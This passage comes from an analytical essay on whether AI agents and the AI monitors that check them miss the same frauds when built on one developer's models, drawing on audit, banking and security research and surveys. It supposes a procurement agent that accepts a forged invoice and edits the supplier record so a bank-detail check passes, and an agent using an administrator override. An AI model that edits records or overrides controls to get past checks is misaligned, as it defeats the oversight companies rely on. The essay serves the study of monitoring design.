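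A second opinion can also depend on the first without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from diagnoses that doctors had already made.

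The evidence on auditors is mixed. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people showed automation bias toward evidence from a blockchain, and interviews in which staff at audited companies described auditors deferring to their tools. But in other studies it cites, auditors who felt undermined about their digital skills discounted a specialist's advice because it relied on AI. None of these findings gives a value for *a*, so the 50% and 90% above are only illustrations. To measure *a*, an experimenter would have to put known errors into AI summaries and count how many the reviewers approved.

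Wang's own experiment tested influence in the other direction, from people to the model. He gave twelve language model configurations, from four families, the role of a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. Each model estimated a figure in the accounts, such as the allowance for customers who won't pay. In one case the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. Somebody then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, but offered no new evidence.

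In most configurations, the models kept their position when challenged by the client's chief financial officer, who had the most obvious reason to pressure them. They gave way to the partner leading the audit, a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm. Adding a career incentive made them change their position less, and they identified the incentive as a threat to independence.

The models' resistance to the client is encouraging, but their deference to colleagues can cost the audit an independent opinion. If a partner tells the model its estimate is too high and it revises the figure, the audit file will contain two similar estimates, but the model's adds no support to the partner's. Wang recommends allowing revisions only when somebody supplies new evidence. The models he tested had no tools, and he measured how far their estimates moved without a correct answer to compare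 them with, so the results don't show whether the pressure made the audits worse.

Human auditors give in to pressure too. In a classic experiment that Wang describes, auditors were more willing to approve a materially misstated balance when a superior instructed them to. He also cites research in which pressure from clients reduced the corrections auditors proposed. People can judge independently of one another, but an auditor who wants to keep a client or please a boss has a reason not to exercise independent judgment.

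### Whether companies will keep paying for people

The argument also assumes that companies will still employ the people who report fraud. If 43% of frauds are discovered through tips and employees supply 55% of the tips, employee tips account for roughly 24% of all discoveries. A company that replaces its accounts department with AI agents removes many of the people who might have reported fraud. The remaining staff may also find it harder to recognize a suspicious invoice if they rarely handle ordinary ones.

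Stefanov made a similar point in Ciobanu's interview, saying that removing investigators entirely risks "knowledge erosion" and that institutions that rely only on AI output become vulnerable. This is one executive's judgment, given without figures on staff cuts or lost skills. He also sees most firms using AI to support investigators rather than replace them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI rather than disappear, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. But they point out that American garment, meatpacking and mining companies neglected safety when they could pass the costs to others, until regulation made them bear those costs. Fraud checks have a similar problem, because a bank bears only part of the harm from a shared blind spot.

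Many small organizations already lack human checks on fraud. In ACFE's cases, 24% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline for reporting fraud, compared with 85% of larger ones. Only 38% had an internal audit department, compared with 92%, and 16% had a dedicated fraud team, compared with 65%. ACFE attributes the gap to limited resources. These organizations may benefit most from a cheap AI monitor, but they have the fewest other ways to catch the fraud it misses.

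### What a fixed rule covers

Deterministic checks aren't affected by fatigue or pressure from a boss, but each one tests only what somebody thought to specify. Suppose the manufacturer's forged invoice, with its new bank details, is for $40,000. It passes three-way matching because the quantities and prices are correct, and it falls below the $50,000 payment limit. After the payment, the ledger and the bank statement both show $40,000 leaving the account, so the bank reconciliation, like the other two checks, works as intended without detecting the fraud.

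In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The problems were in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Similarly, testing the three-way matching software more thoroughly would not help the manufacturer, because its requirements don't include checking bank details.

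A rule that compares the invoice's bank details with those on file addresses this fraud only if the file is accurate, and the purchasing agent may have permission to edit the file. An agent that accepts the forged invoice as genuine might treat the new details as a change of bank and update the supplier's record before it queues the payment. The details would then match, and the rule would not flag the payment.

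If the agent did this for half of the 460 forgeries that escaped the AI checks, the rule would stop 230 of them instead of all 460. It would miss only invoices that had already fooled the agent, even though the rule contains no model.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in self-driving cars in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). Engineers can build a simple, reliable guard that tests each planned maneuver for safety. But if the guard relies on the car's own machine-learned picture of the road, it will approve a dangerous maneuver whenever that picture is wrong. Automatic emergency braking avoids this by using its own simple sensor, such as radar, but it covers a narrow range of dangers and sometimes brakes when it shouldn't.

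For the manufacturer, a separate sensor might be a supplier file that the agent can read but not change. Someone would phone the supplier on a previously verified number before changing any bank details. The reconciliation software would collect statements directly from the bank, and an auditor sending confirmations would find the addresses independently, since the forger could answer a letter sent to the address on a forged invoice. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but they say it is hard to demonstrate the benefit in any particular case or estimate its size.

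Human fraudsters already interfere with the records that checks depend on. In ACFE's cases, 28% created fraudulent electronic documents or files, 19% created false transactions in the accounting system and 7% forced or altered a reconciliation. Examiners named overriding an existing control as the main weakness in 19% of cases. Fixed rules usually have an override for emergencies, and an agent with an administrator's login may be able to use it.

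## The case that better monitors matter more than different ones

Fixed rules cover only what somebody thought to specify, so a company that uses agents will probably want an AI monitor for everything else. The best one on the market may run on a model from the same developer as the agent's model. A monitor that runs on another developer's model may share fewer blind spots with the agent but catch less fraud overall. People who put quality first would buy the better monitor, and calculations often support that choice.

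### How much overlap a strong monitor can afford

Suppose the manufacturer's procurement agent receives 10,000 forged invoices, catches 9,000 and approves the other 1,000. A strong same-developer monitor catches 60% of those 1,000, while a weak cross-developer monitor catches 35% (both percentages are invented). The strong monitor lets 400 forged invoices through, and the weak one lets 650 through. If the company rejected the strong monitor because of who developed its model, and used the weak one instead, it would approve 250 more forged invoices.

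The 60% already includes the effect of shared blind spots. Suppose the strong monitor catches 90% of forged invoices in general, so it does much worse on the ones that fooled the agent. The weak monitor has no blind spots in common with the agent and catches 35% of everything. Dividing the earlier formula for a joint miss by the agent's miss rate, pA, gives the proportion of the agent's misses that the monitor also misses:

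P(monitor misses, given that the agent missed) = pB + ρ·√(pB(1 − pB)(1 − pA)/pA)

When the agent and the strong monitor each miss 10% of forgeries, this simplifies to 0.10 + 0.9ρ. A catch rate of 60% therefore means a miss correlation of about 0.33. The two monitors are equally good when the strong one misses 65% of what the agent missed:

0.10 + 0.9ρ = 0.65, so ρ ≈ 0.61

| Correlation between the strong monitor and the agent | Forgeries it catches out of the agent's 1,000 misses |
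|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 0.33 | 600 |
| 0.44 | 504 |
| 0.61 | 350, the same as the weak monitor |
| 0.89 | 99 |

The correlation of 0.44 comes from Kohli's nine models, most of which had different developers, so the figure for two models from one developer could well be higher. The correlation of 0.89 for a same-developer monitor follows from Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumed beta factor of 0.90. The ranking reverses between these two values, and neither comes from a test of fraud monitors. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same miss rate for every reviewer, so their calculation doesn't compare good monitors with poor ones and can't show which ranking is right.

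Even a slight correlation between the weak monitor's misses and the agent's would also greatly reduce the weak monitor's advantage. At a correlation of 0.1, it would catch about 207 of the 1,000 forgeries instead of 350. The strong monitor would then catch more as long as its own correlation with the agent stayed below 0.77.

In this example, a company that can afford two monitors should choose the first for quality and the second for how much it differs from the agent and the first monitor. The strong monitor leaves 400 forged invoices undetected. The weak monitor catches 140 of them if its misses are unrelated to those of both the agent and the strong monitor. A second strong monitor from the agent's developer would catch only about 40, assuming the common-shock model and the same correlation of 0.33.

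### Evidence on skill and its limits

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), by independent researcher Jha, compared 24 language models on one kind of code-review task and found that skill mattered, while combining models from different developers gave no detectable gain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), by Chen, who works at the company KAIKAKU, similarly found that combining models to answer questions rarely beat using the best one. A developer that sells both agents and monitors would have a commercial interest in this conclusion, so buyers should want outside evidence for it.

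In one of Chen's tests, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model to trust on each question, but none closed more than about 9% of the gap between those two figures. But a fraud team doesn't have to choose, because it can hold a payment whenever any monitor raises an alert, so it might benefit from different models in a way that Chen's methods could not.

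Adding a second, different monitor can reduce misses, but it also raises more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 2% of genuine invoices and their errors are independent, staff have to clear nearly 4% of those invoices. A better monitor can reduce both misses and false alarms, which is a good reason to improve the first monitor before adding another.

Chen's results also show why average accuracy is not enough. In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about eight such failures. Seventeen is a small number, and mathematics differs from fraud detection, but choosing the most accurate model in the group, or one from a different developer in the group, would not have solved any of those problems. A company whose models all miss the same fraud needs a different kind of check,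 such as a phone call to the supplier.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how different a set of models is. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found more correlation between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same one. This supports putting a monitor's quality ahead of its difference from the agent, since a model from another developer may not bring new strengths. But it also suggests that a company could increase the overlap between its agent and monitor by upgrading both to the best models available.

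Very high correlations do occur. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.92, but in part of the experiment one agent passed its work to the other, so the first agent's failure could have caused the second's.

### A defense of shared algorithms

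*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the most detailed defense of shared algorithms. Raghavan also co-wrote the earlier proof that two firms can make worse hires by sharing an algorithm. The paper covers decisions about people, mainly hiring, and responds to objections about exclusion, agency and information. Some of these responses also apply to a monitor that checks an agent, but others depend on features of the job market.

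The exclusion objection is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, a person rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm may change who is left out, but it doesn't leave out more people, because the number of jobs stays the same. If the shared algorithm ranks you second, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second firm hires you. With separate algorithms, you could rank second on every list and still have no job.

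This reply doesn't work for invoices, because they don't compete for a fixed number of places. Ten companies with the same blind spot can all pay a forged invoice, with no limit on the total paid. Hedden and Raghavan concede the point for film awards, where a shared ranking would exclude more people because every jury could choose the same actor. Similarly, if a shared monitor wrongly flags an honest supplier's invoices, all the supplier's customers might hold payment at once.

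The agency objection contains two opposite worries. A shared algorithm might give people too little control, because they couldn't learn from one rejection and do better at the next firm. Or it might give them too much, because everyone could learn to game the same target. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sensible algorithm would consider new qualifications, and that separate algorithms can be gamed too, since an applicant might do better by studying one firm's test than by becoming more qualified. They suggest averaging several algorithms into one, so that real improvement raises the score more than a trick that works on only one of them.

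A forger can't respond by improving, because a forged invoice is still forged however well it scores. Averaging may make forgery harder, but it can't make honesty the better strategy. Separate monitors don't stop a forger from studying one company's system either, though they do limit how many other companies the same trick will work on.

Hedden and Raghavan take the information objection more seriously. In their hiring simulations, with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms chose better people than firms sharing one algorithm of equal quality. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best. This applies fairly well to monitoring. One monitor that checks invoices, supplier records and login activity might catch a fraud that three monitors with one source each would miss. But the combined algorithm did well because it contained many independent estimates,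 which supports putting different models inside one product more than it supports relying on a single model. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that combining models is always practical, since somebody still has to build each one.

They find a second version of the information objection perhaps the most compelling of all. An algorithm that always picks whatever looks best may never discover that it underrated something. They prove that, in a simple repeated choice between two options, one group sharing all its information fails to identify the better option more often than several separate groups do, given a long enough period. A monitor can have the same problem. If it passes a certain kind of forged invoice, nobody investigates the payment, and the case never enters the records used to train the next version. If every company uses that monitor, they may all fail to learn about the fraud. Checking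 a random sample of the payments it passed would help, much as Google and Netflix sometimes show users lower-rated results to learn how they respond.

### Repairing one model for everybody

Hedden and Raghavan briefly mention another advantage of a shared algorithm. Discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every hiring decision comes from one ranking than when the outcome depends on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. Similarly, if a thousand companies use one model and somebody discovers that it overlooks altered bank details, the developer can correct it once. If they use ten different models, each developer has to find out whether its own has the flaw, and customers of the slowest developer remain exposed longest.

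A flaw in one shared model may be quicker to fix than the same flaw in ten separate models, but the repair can't begin until somebody notices the problem, and the shared model won't flag a fraud it can't recognize. As an invented example, suppose a flaw goes unnoticed for 90 days, after which ten developers would need 30 days to fix it everywhere and a single developer would need two. Sharing the model reduces the total exposure from 120 days to 92. But if sharing also delays discovery by more than 28 days, because no company has a different monitor that catches the fraud, the companies would have been better off with ten models.

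The person who notices could be an unpaid supplier, a bank employee or an auditor who examines original documents. They don't have to be better than the monitor on average, as long as they can see what it missed. They also need a way to stop payments without the shared model's approval. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that an attacker who has compromised a shared model has compromised every check that runs on it, so the power to halt the system must come from outside. A person could hold that power, or a simple fixed rule could trigger the halt if a person takes responsibility for its settings.

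### The cost of several vendors, and of people

A second vendor means another contract, another security review and another company with access to invoices and bank details. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which criticizes shared algorithms, gives cost as one reason for their spread, because few organizations have the resources to build their own. More vendors also give attackers more places to break in. If each vendor has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year and the breaches are unrelated, using three vendors raises the chance of at least one breach to about 3%.

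Limiting each monitor's permissions reduces this risk. A monitor that can read invoices but can't release money or edit supplier records is less useful to an intruder.

Giving monitors separate evidence, such as statements collected directly from the bank, may help more than adding a second brand of model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approved actions by majority vote, all using the same faulty evidence. They approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Changing only the model labels reduced this to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the fault into the evidence, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but can't show how often real monitors fail this way.

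People are an expensive alternative and, as the fraud examiners' survey showed, are often slow to notice fraud. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers make correlated errors too, such as overrating attractive candidates. Automated systems can be very good at finding faults. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which autonomous systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 real ones.

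Ghanem accepts that people share biases, but he expects people and models to miss different things because they learn in different ways and from different material. He also cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to form their own judgment before seeing its answer. At the manufacturer, that would mean showing the employee the invoice and the supplier's record before the monitor's verdict.

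## Which models check payments, networks and company accounts today

The risk from shared models depends partly on how many checks use language models. If banks and auditors run most of their checks on two or three developers' models, the tendency of those models to miss the same frauds could determine how many forged invoices a manufacturer pays. That tendency affects only part of the protection if most checks still run on other technology. Public information is patchy because companies announce products months before anyone can buy them, and surveys often count a pilot in one office the same as a system that handles every payment.

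### From fraud score to suspicious-activity report

When the manufacturer's agent releases a payment, the bank's transaction-scoring model calculates a risk score from facts such as the amount, the receiving account and the customer's payment history. The bank blocks the payments with the worst scores and raises alerts about some others. An analyst triages each alert, quickly deciding whether it needs a closer look, and an investigator takes the ones that do. If the activity still looks criminal, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report. Checks for money laundering follow much the same steps but focus on patterns across many payments.

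Language models are entering this process at the later stages. Stefanov, the fraud-software executive who considers them too slow for scoring, says in Ciobanu's article that a score is needed in under 200 milliseconds and that claims of faster language models lack evidence. He also expects the cost of running one on every transaction to cancel out the savings from preventing fraud. Language models are better suited to investigation, because an analyst spends much of a case switching between screens, copying details and typing notes. Stefanov's company sells AI tools, so he has an interest in recommending them for investigation but no obvious reason to rule them out for scoring. He was speaking in January 2026, and both speed and price could change. For now, though, language models stay out of real-time screening, which he credits with more than 80% of the benefit a bank wants from its financial-crime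 controls.

In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported. This technique adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Transformers, the type of model that includes today's language models, accounted for 10%. These figures cover every use of AI at the firms, from insurance pricing to customer service, so they don't show the split for fraud alone. A third of firms used AI to detect fraud.

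Like a fixed rule, this older kind of model is immune to instructions hidden in a supplier's note. Banks are also adding newer specialized models. According to PYMNTS's summary of the views of Paul Chang of Amazon Web Services, banks combine existing machine-learning systems with graph neural networks, which look for connections between accounts, and transaction foundation models, which learn from payment records. If many banks rented the same transaction foundation model, they might share a blind spot, but probably a different one from a language model's.

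The companies that sell fraud detection also tend to be specialists. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 146 AI vendors. Of those that sell only to financial services, 47% offered event detection, the category that includes fraud detection, compared with 26% of general-purpose vendors. About 58% of the financial firms surveyed use AI for fraud detection, including those still piloting it.

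These facts change the estimate for the manufacturer's 10,000 forged invoices. Suppose the second approval, the security alert review and the audit all run on language models, but the bank's fraud score does not. With the earlier shared-cause figure of 4.6%, the three language-model checks miss 462 invoices. If the fraud score misses 10% of those, for unrelated reasons, 46 remain undetected. Even if 90% of the language models' misses have a shared cause, as Ghanem and Al-Bander assume for models from one developer, the score reduces the number of undetected invoices from about 900 to about 90. The score may well miss more than 10% of this type of fraud, because the bank sees only an ordinary amount going to a new account. Even if it missed half, it would reduce the 462 to 231.

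The score helps only if the bank acts on it. Suppose the bank sends the 416 payments it flagged to a language model for triage, and the model wrongly clears half of them. Another 208 forged invoices then go through, for a total of 254. The total would be higher if the triage model tended to clear the same invoices that the other language models had already missed.

### An investigator's assistant built on Claude

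Banks can now buy a language-model agent for this stage. FIS, a US company whose software keeps the account records at many banks, sells an agent that investigates possible money laundering and runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, reported in October that any US bank could buy it, including those that were not FIS customers. The site had reported in May, when FIS and Anthropic announced the agent, that BMO and Amalgamated Bank were working on it with them. By October, Amalgamated was deploying it.

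The agent works alongside a bank's existing transaction monitoring, which still raises the alerts. For each alert, the agent compares the activity with the customer's type, history and expected behavior. It then gathers the evidence, recommends what to do and explains why. In FIS's example, the agent distinguishes a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept below the federal reporting threshold. Every statement in the agent's summary links to a source record, and an analyst must explicitly confirm before a case can be closed.

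Amalgamated projects that the agent will cut the time spent on first-level alert review by more than 90%, on deeper case investigation by about 98% and on writing the narrative for suspicious-activity reports by more than 80%. These figures come from comparing the bank's current process with what it expects the agent to do, and the bank has not reported results from live use.

The 98% figure implies that analysts spend far less time analyzing cases, as well as less time assembling data. FIS cites research in which analysts spent 40% to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If Amalgamated's analysts are similar, automating all of that work would save at most 60%. To reach 98%, the time people spend on analysis would have to fall from at least 40% of the old total to 2%, a cut of at least 95%. A case that once took five hours would then get six minutes of human attention. In that time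 an analyst could follow some of the links to source records, but probably not many, so the human confirmation would depend heavily on the agent's summary.

The agent's accuracy would also be easy to misjudge. FIS cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives. At that rate, an agent that recommended closing every alert would be right at least 90% of the time but catch no wrongdoing. To judge how well the agent monitors, a bank therefore has to count the genuine cases it recommends closing, rather than rely on how often it agrees with analysts.

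How far other banks will go is uncertain. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reported on a survey of Hong Kong financial institutions conducted between January and July 2026. The survey found that 13% already used AI agents and 56% planned to. More than 70% were interested in exploring agents for transaction monitoring and fraud detection over the next three to five years, though this does not show that they had bought any.

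In CCAF's survey, 28% of vendors that sell only to financial services offered products that could run fully autonomously, without human confirmation. The report gives transaction monitoring and alert triage as examples of suitable tasks. A bank that buys one of these products can still require a person to approve each decision.

### How few developers supply the financial industry

The FIS agent's model supplier is public, but most vendors don't advertise theirs. Industry-wide surveys give a rough idea of how often two products are likely to rely on the same model developer.

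The newest UK evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth edition of its survey with the FCA. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the three largest suppliers of model APIs (the connections through which a company's software sends requests to a developer's model) accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported. The share was lower in earlier editions.

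| UK financial firms | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest model suppliers | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The direction of change is probably right, but the 2024 and 2026 columns aren't strictly comparable. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents, who listed up to three model providers each. The 2026 survey had 196, and The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and they don't represent the whole sector.

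The chance that an agent and its monitor share a developer depends on how the top three suppliers divide their 54% share, not only on the total. If each had 18%, two of these supplier relationships picked at random would both involve the same one of the three about 10% of the time (3 × 0.18²). If one supplier had nearly all of the 54%, the chance would approach 29%. But companies don't choose suppliers at random. A company-wide contract with one developer makes a match more likely, while a policy of using several makes it less likely.

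Among 342 financial firms in CCAF's international survey, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. Firms could name more than one developer. The counts for the ten developers compared add up to 896, or about 2.6 developers per firm. The average firm could therefore run an agent on one developer's model and its monitor on another's without signing a new contract. The survey doesn't record which model does which job, so it can't show whether firms do this.

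Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents to the UK survey had deployed agents, but mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. An agent with its own payment authority, like the manufacturer's, is therefore still unusual among these firms. The survey covers only financial firms, and other companies may be more or less cautious.

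Firms may also know who supplies a model without understanding it well. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, according to The Legal 500. Outside suppliers provided 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024.

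Vendors can also change the model after the sale. Members of the AI Consortium, an industry group that the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair, said firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which often arrive at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A bank that chose a monitor built on a different developer's model from the system it checks could end up with both running on the same developer's models after an update. The bank might not find out unless its contract required the vendor to report the change.

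### Security alerts and the models that sort them

Security teams have a queue of alerts much like the fraud team's, most of which come from fixed rules and specialized statistical models. Newer products then use a language model to gather related records, summarize what happened and recommend whether to close or escalate the alert.

The protection a deterministic rule provides still depends on the model that handles its alerts. If the manufacturer's procurement agent logs in at three in the morning and edits forty supplier records, the rule can raise an alert because of the time and the number of edits. Whether anyone investigates then depends on the triage, and a language model might classify the edits as part of the agent's job.

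Microsoft announced Security Copilot in March 2023 as built on OpenAI's GPT-4, but that announcement is more than three years old and can't establish which model customers use now. Google builds its own Gemini models into its security operations software. CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI and Palo Alto Networks' Cortex are competing brands, but buyers can't tell from the names who developed the underlying models and have to ask.

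A company that buys its AI agents and its security software from one vendor can end up with models from the same developer in both. Microsoft and Google each sell security products and AI agents for office work. A customer might buy both from one vendor because of the price or because they work together, without considering whether the agent and the software that investigates it use the same model family.

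Evidence on adoption is even thinner. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 37% of firms used AI for cybersecurity, but that figure covers every kind of AI, so it doesn't show how many used language models. In 2026, according to Lewis Silkin, many firms still expected to deploy AI tools in security operations, the search for vulnerabilities and incident response. They have a strong reason to, since 80% thought the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI would have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. But these plans don't show that language models review firms' alerts today.

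### What the Big Four's agreements cover

The four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG and EY, sell tax and consulting services as well as audits, so an AI agreement with one of them may have little to do with auditing.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares*, describes KPMG's agreement with Anthropic as the most sweeping commitment to AI by any of the Big Four firms. KPMG is building Claude into Digital Gateway, its platform for client work, and giving all 276,000 staff access. But the executives who explained the deal in May 2026 talked about tax and advising private equity firms. The deal isn't exclusive, and KPMG still works with Microsoft and Google.

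Even if every KPMG auditor can open Claude, that doesn't show that any of them use it to test a company's accounts. Lichtenberg reports that KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin studied more than 1.4 million interactions between KPMG staff and AI. According to one KPMG executive, only 5% led to meaningful outcomes.

PwC has disclosed more about its audit tools than about the models behind them. CFO Brew's November 2025 article *A look at PwC’s ‘next generation’ audit* describes eight tools, some in use and others in pilots. One was a chatbot that PwC staff had used for a year to answer questions about accounting and auditing standards. Another, Evidence Match, automatically compared two records, for example in tests of accounts payable. PwC hoped to have an AI-integrated process covering the whole audit ready for calendar 2026 audits.

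CFO Brew also reports that PwC first announced in 2023 a $1 billion investment in an initial three-year relationship with OpenAI. In May 2026, PwC announced a separate agreement to use Claude. Its audit tools could use models from either developer or both, and a matching tool may not need a language model for every step. The agreements alone don't show which model would read the manufacturer's invoices.

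EY has gone furthest towards using agents in ordinary audits. Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (April 2026) reported that EY was starting to give agent-based tools to audit teams worldwide. EY intends to use the tools in every stage of its audits over the next two years. Deloitte announced an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to make Claude available across the firm but, as with KPMG's agreement, this does not establish what its auditors use the model for.

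Internal audit departments use AI widely, but mostly for work other than testing. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports a Gartner survey in which 93% of audit leaders said they used AI. The common uses were research, brainstorming risks, planning and drafting reports. Only 30% used it to test transactions or write the code for tests. In departments that don't use it for testing, a weakness in a language model could still lead auditors to overlook a risk when they plan an audit, but a person or an ordinary program would test the transactions.

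### KPMG's hundred agents

The fullest public description of AI agents carrying out an audit comes from a KPMG trial called Project Exponential. The Irish Times reported that KPMG used more than 100 agents to review the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies on the London stock market. A normal audit team worked in parallel, and KPMG relied only on that team's work to sign off the accounts.

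Staff built the agents in four months. They set the agents' objectives and supplied information about the company, including previous audits. The agents worked together to gather and analyze data, draft conclusions and suggest next steps. Staff checked the work from time to time and challenged the conclusions, and an audit partner signed off the experimental version.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents sometimes asked "better questions" than the human team and went much deeper in several cases. But in one area, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to intervene. KPMG can trace what each agent read down to individual characters. This should help people investigate a failure like this one, but it doesn't help them discover a failure that both the agents and the staff missed.

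The trial is good evidence that agents can attempt every phase of a large audit but weak evidence that they do it well, because the praise comes from the firm that built the system and hopes to sell it. KPMG's public account also doesn't count the errors found only by the agents, only by people, or by both, so readers can't tell how far agents and human auditors miss different things. The agents' dependence on previous audits could make their mistakes more like the human team's.

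The agents worked on different parts of the audit, so they did not give 100 separate opinions on the company's accounts. If one agent misread the terms of a loan and another used its summary to judge whether the company could repay, the second agent would repeat the mistake even if it ran on a different model.

KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits and eventually offer AI-based audits to clients. Burnet said the technology was not yet ready for thousands of audits and few companies had data clean enough for the agents. PwC has run several parallel audits of its own and, like KPMG, did not rely on them. In research cited by The Irish Times, 23% of audit committee chairs, who help hire auditors, had only "limited" confidence in AI.

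### One developer on both sides

The companies that sell language models to auditors also sell them to the finance departments that auditors examine. In May 2026, Anthropic released finance agents for tasks including reconciling accounts and reviewing financial statements. The same month, OpenAI and PwC announced a joint project to build agents for accounting, treasury and reporting.

Restrictions on selling advisory services to audit clients can stop PwC from advising a company whose accounts it audits, but they apply to the accounting firm, not the AI model. If PwC builds a company's finance agent on an OpenAI model, another firm can audit the results with a different tool built on the same model. The Irish Times also reports the regulator's warning about threats to auditors' independence, but that warning concerned auditors who use insights from AI agents to advise their clients.

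The same thing could happen without an accounting firm. The manufacturer might run its procurement agent on Claude while its bank investigates alerts with the FIS agent. The two would then have separately bought products that use one developer's models. This is less worrying than the same overlap inside one company, because the FIS agent would read the bank's own payment records instead of the manufacturer's files. But if both agents received the same forged invoice as evidence, a weakness in Claude could affect both.

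In what has been published about FIS, Amalgamated, KPMG, PwC and EY, no organization has confirmed that it runs both an agent and that agent's monitor on models from the same developer. Some organizations may well do so, given how many firms use OpenAI's models, but showing this would require identifying both models at the same company. KPMG's client is anonymous, and The Irish Times doesn't identify the developer whose models ran the trial. The supplier of Amalgamated's monitor is known, but the bank would also have to disclose which agents, if any, act on the accounts that the monitor investigates.

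FIS's plans come closest to running separate checks on the same AI models. The Paypers lists customer onboarding, credit decisions, deposit retention and fraud prevention as future jobs for agents on the same platform, with Claude models providing the reasoning. At a bank that bought the full set, one Claude-based agent could help accept a new customer and another could later investigate that customer's payments.

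Suppose the onboarding agent accepts forged documents that present a shell company as a busy wholesaler. The investigation agent later compares the company's payments with what the bank expects from such a wholesaler, and large transfers look normal. A different developer's model might make the same mistake, because it would use the same false customer record. If both agents use models from the same developer, there is an added risk that the investigation agent will also accept the forged documents when it rechecks them.

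Regulators can't easily fill in the missing information. CCAF found that only a fraction of them collect data on the outside AI suppliers that financial firms depend on, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years. Even a complete list of suppliers would also need to record which model performs each task, its version, and the evidence it receives.

| Check | Usual technology | Known model supplier | Strength of evidence |
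|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud scoring | Specialized statistical models and fixed rules | Usually no language model | Moderate: industry accounts agree, but the survey of model types dates from 2024 and covers all uses of AI |
| Fraud and money-laundering investigation | Human investigators, with some agents starting to gather evidence and draft reports | Anthropic, for the FIS agent | Strong for that product's supplier; weak for how many banks use such agents |
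| Security alert triage | Rules and statistical models raise alerts; language models are starting to sort them | OpenAI for Microsoft's product at its 2023 launch; Google for its own | Weak: little public data on current use |
| Internal audit | People, who use AI mainly for research, planning and drafting | Not established | Moderate on use, from one survey; none on suppliers |
| External audit | People with AI tools, plus agents in trials and early rollouts | Not established for the audit tools; PwC has firm-wide agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and KPMG and Deloitte with Anthropic | Good that trials and rollouts are happening; weak on suppliers and results |

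## Whether models from the same developer miss the same faults

If the manufacturer discovers that its procurement agent and invoice monitor run on models from the same developer, it could move the monitor to another developer's model. Whether that would catch more forged invoices depends on two things that are easy to confuse.

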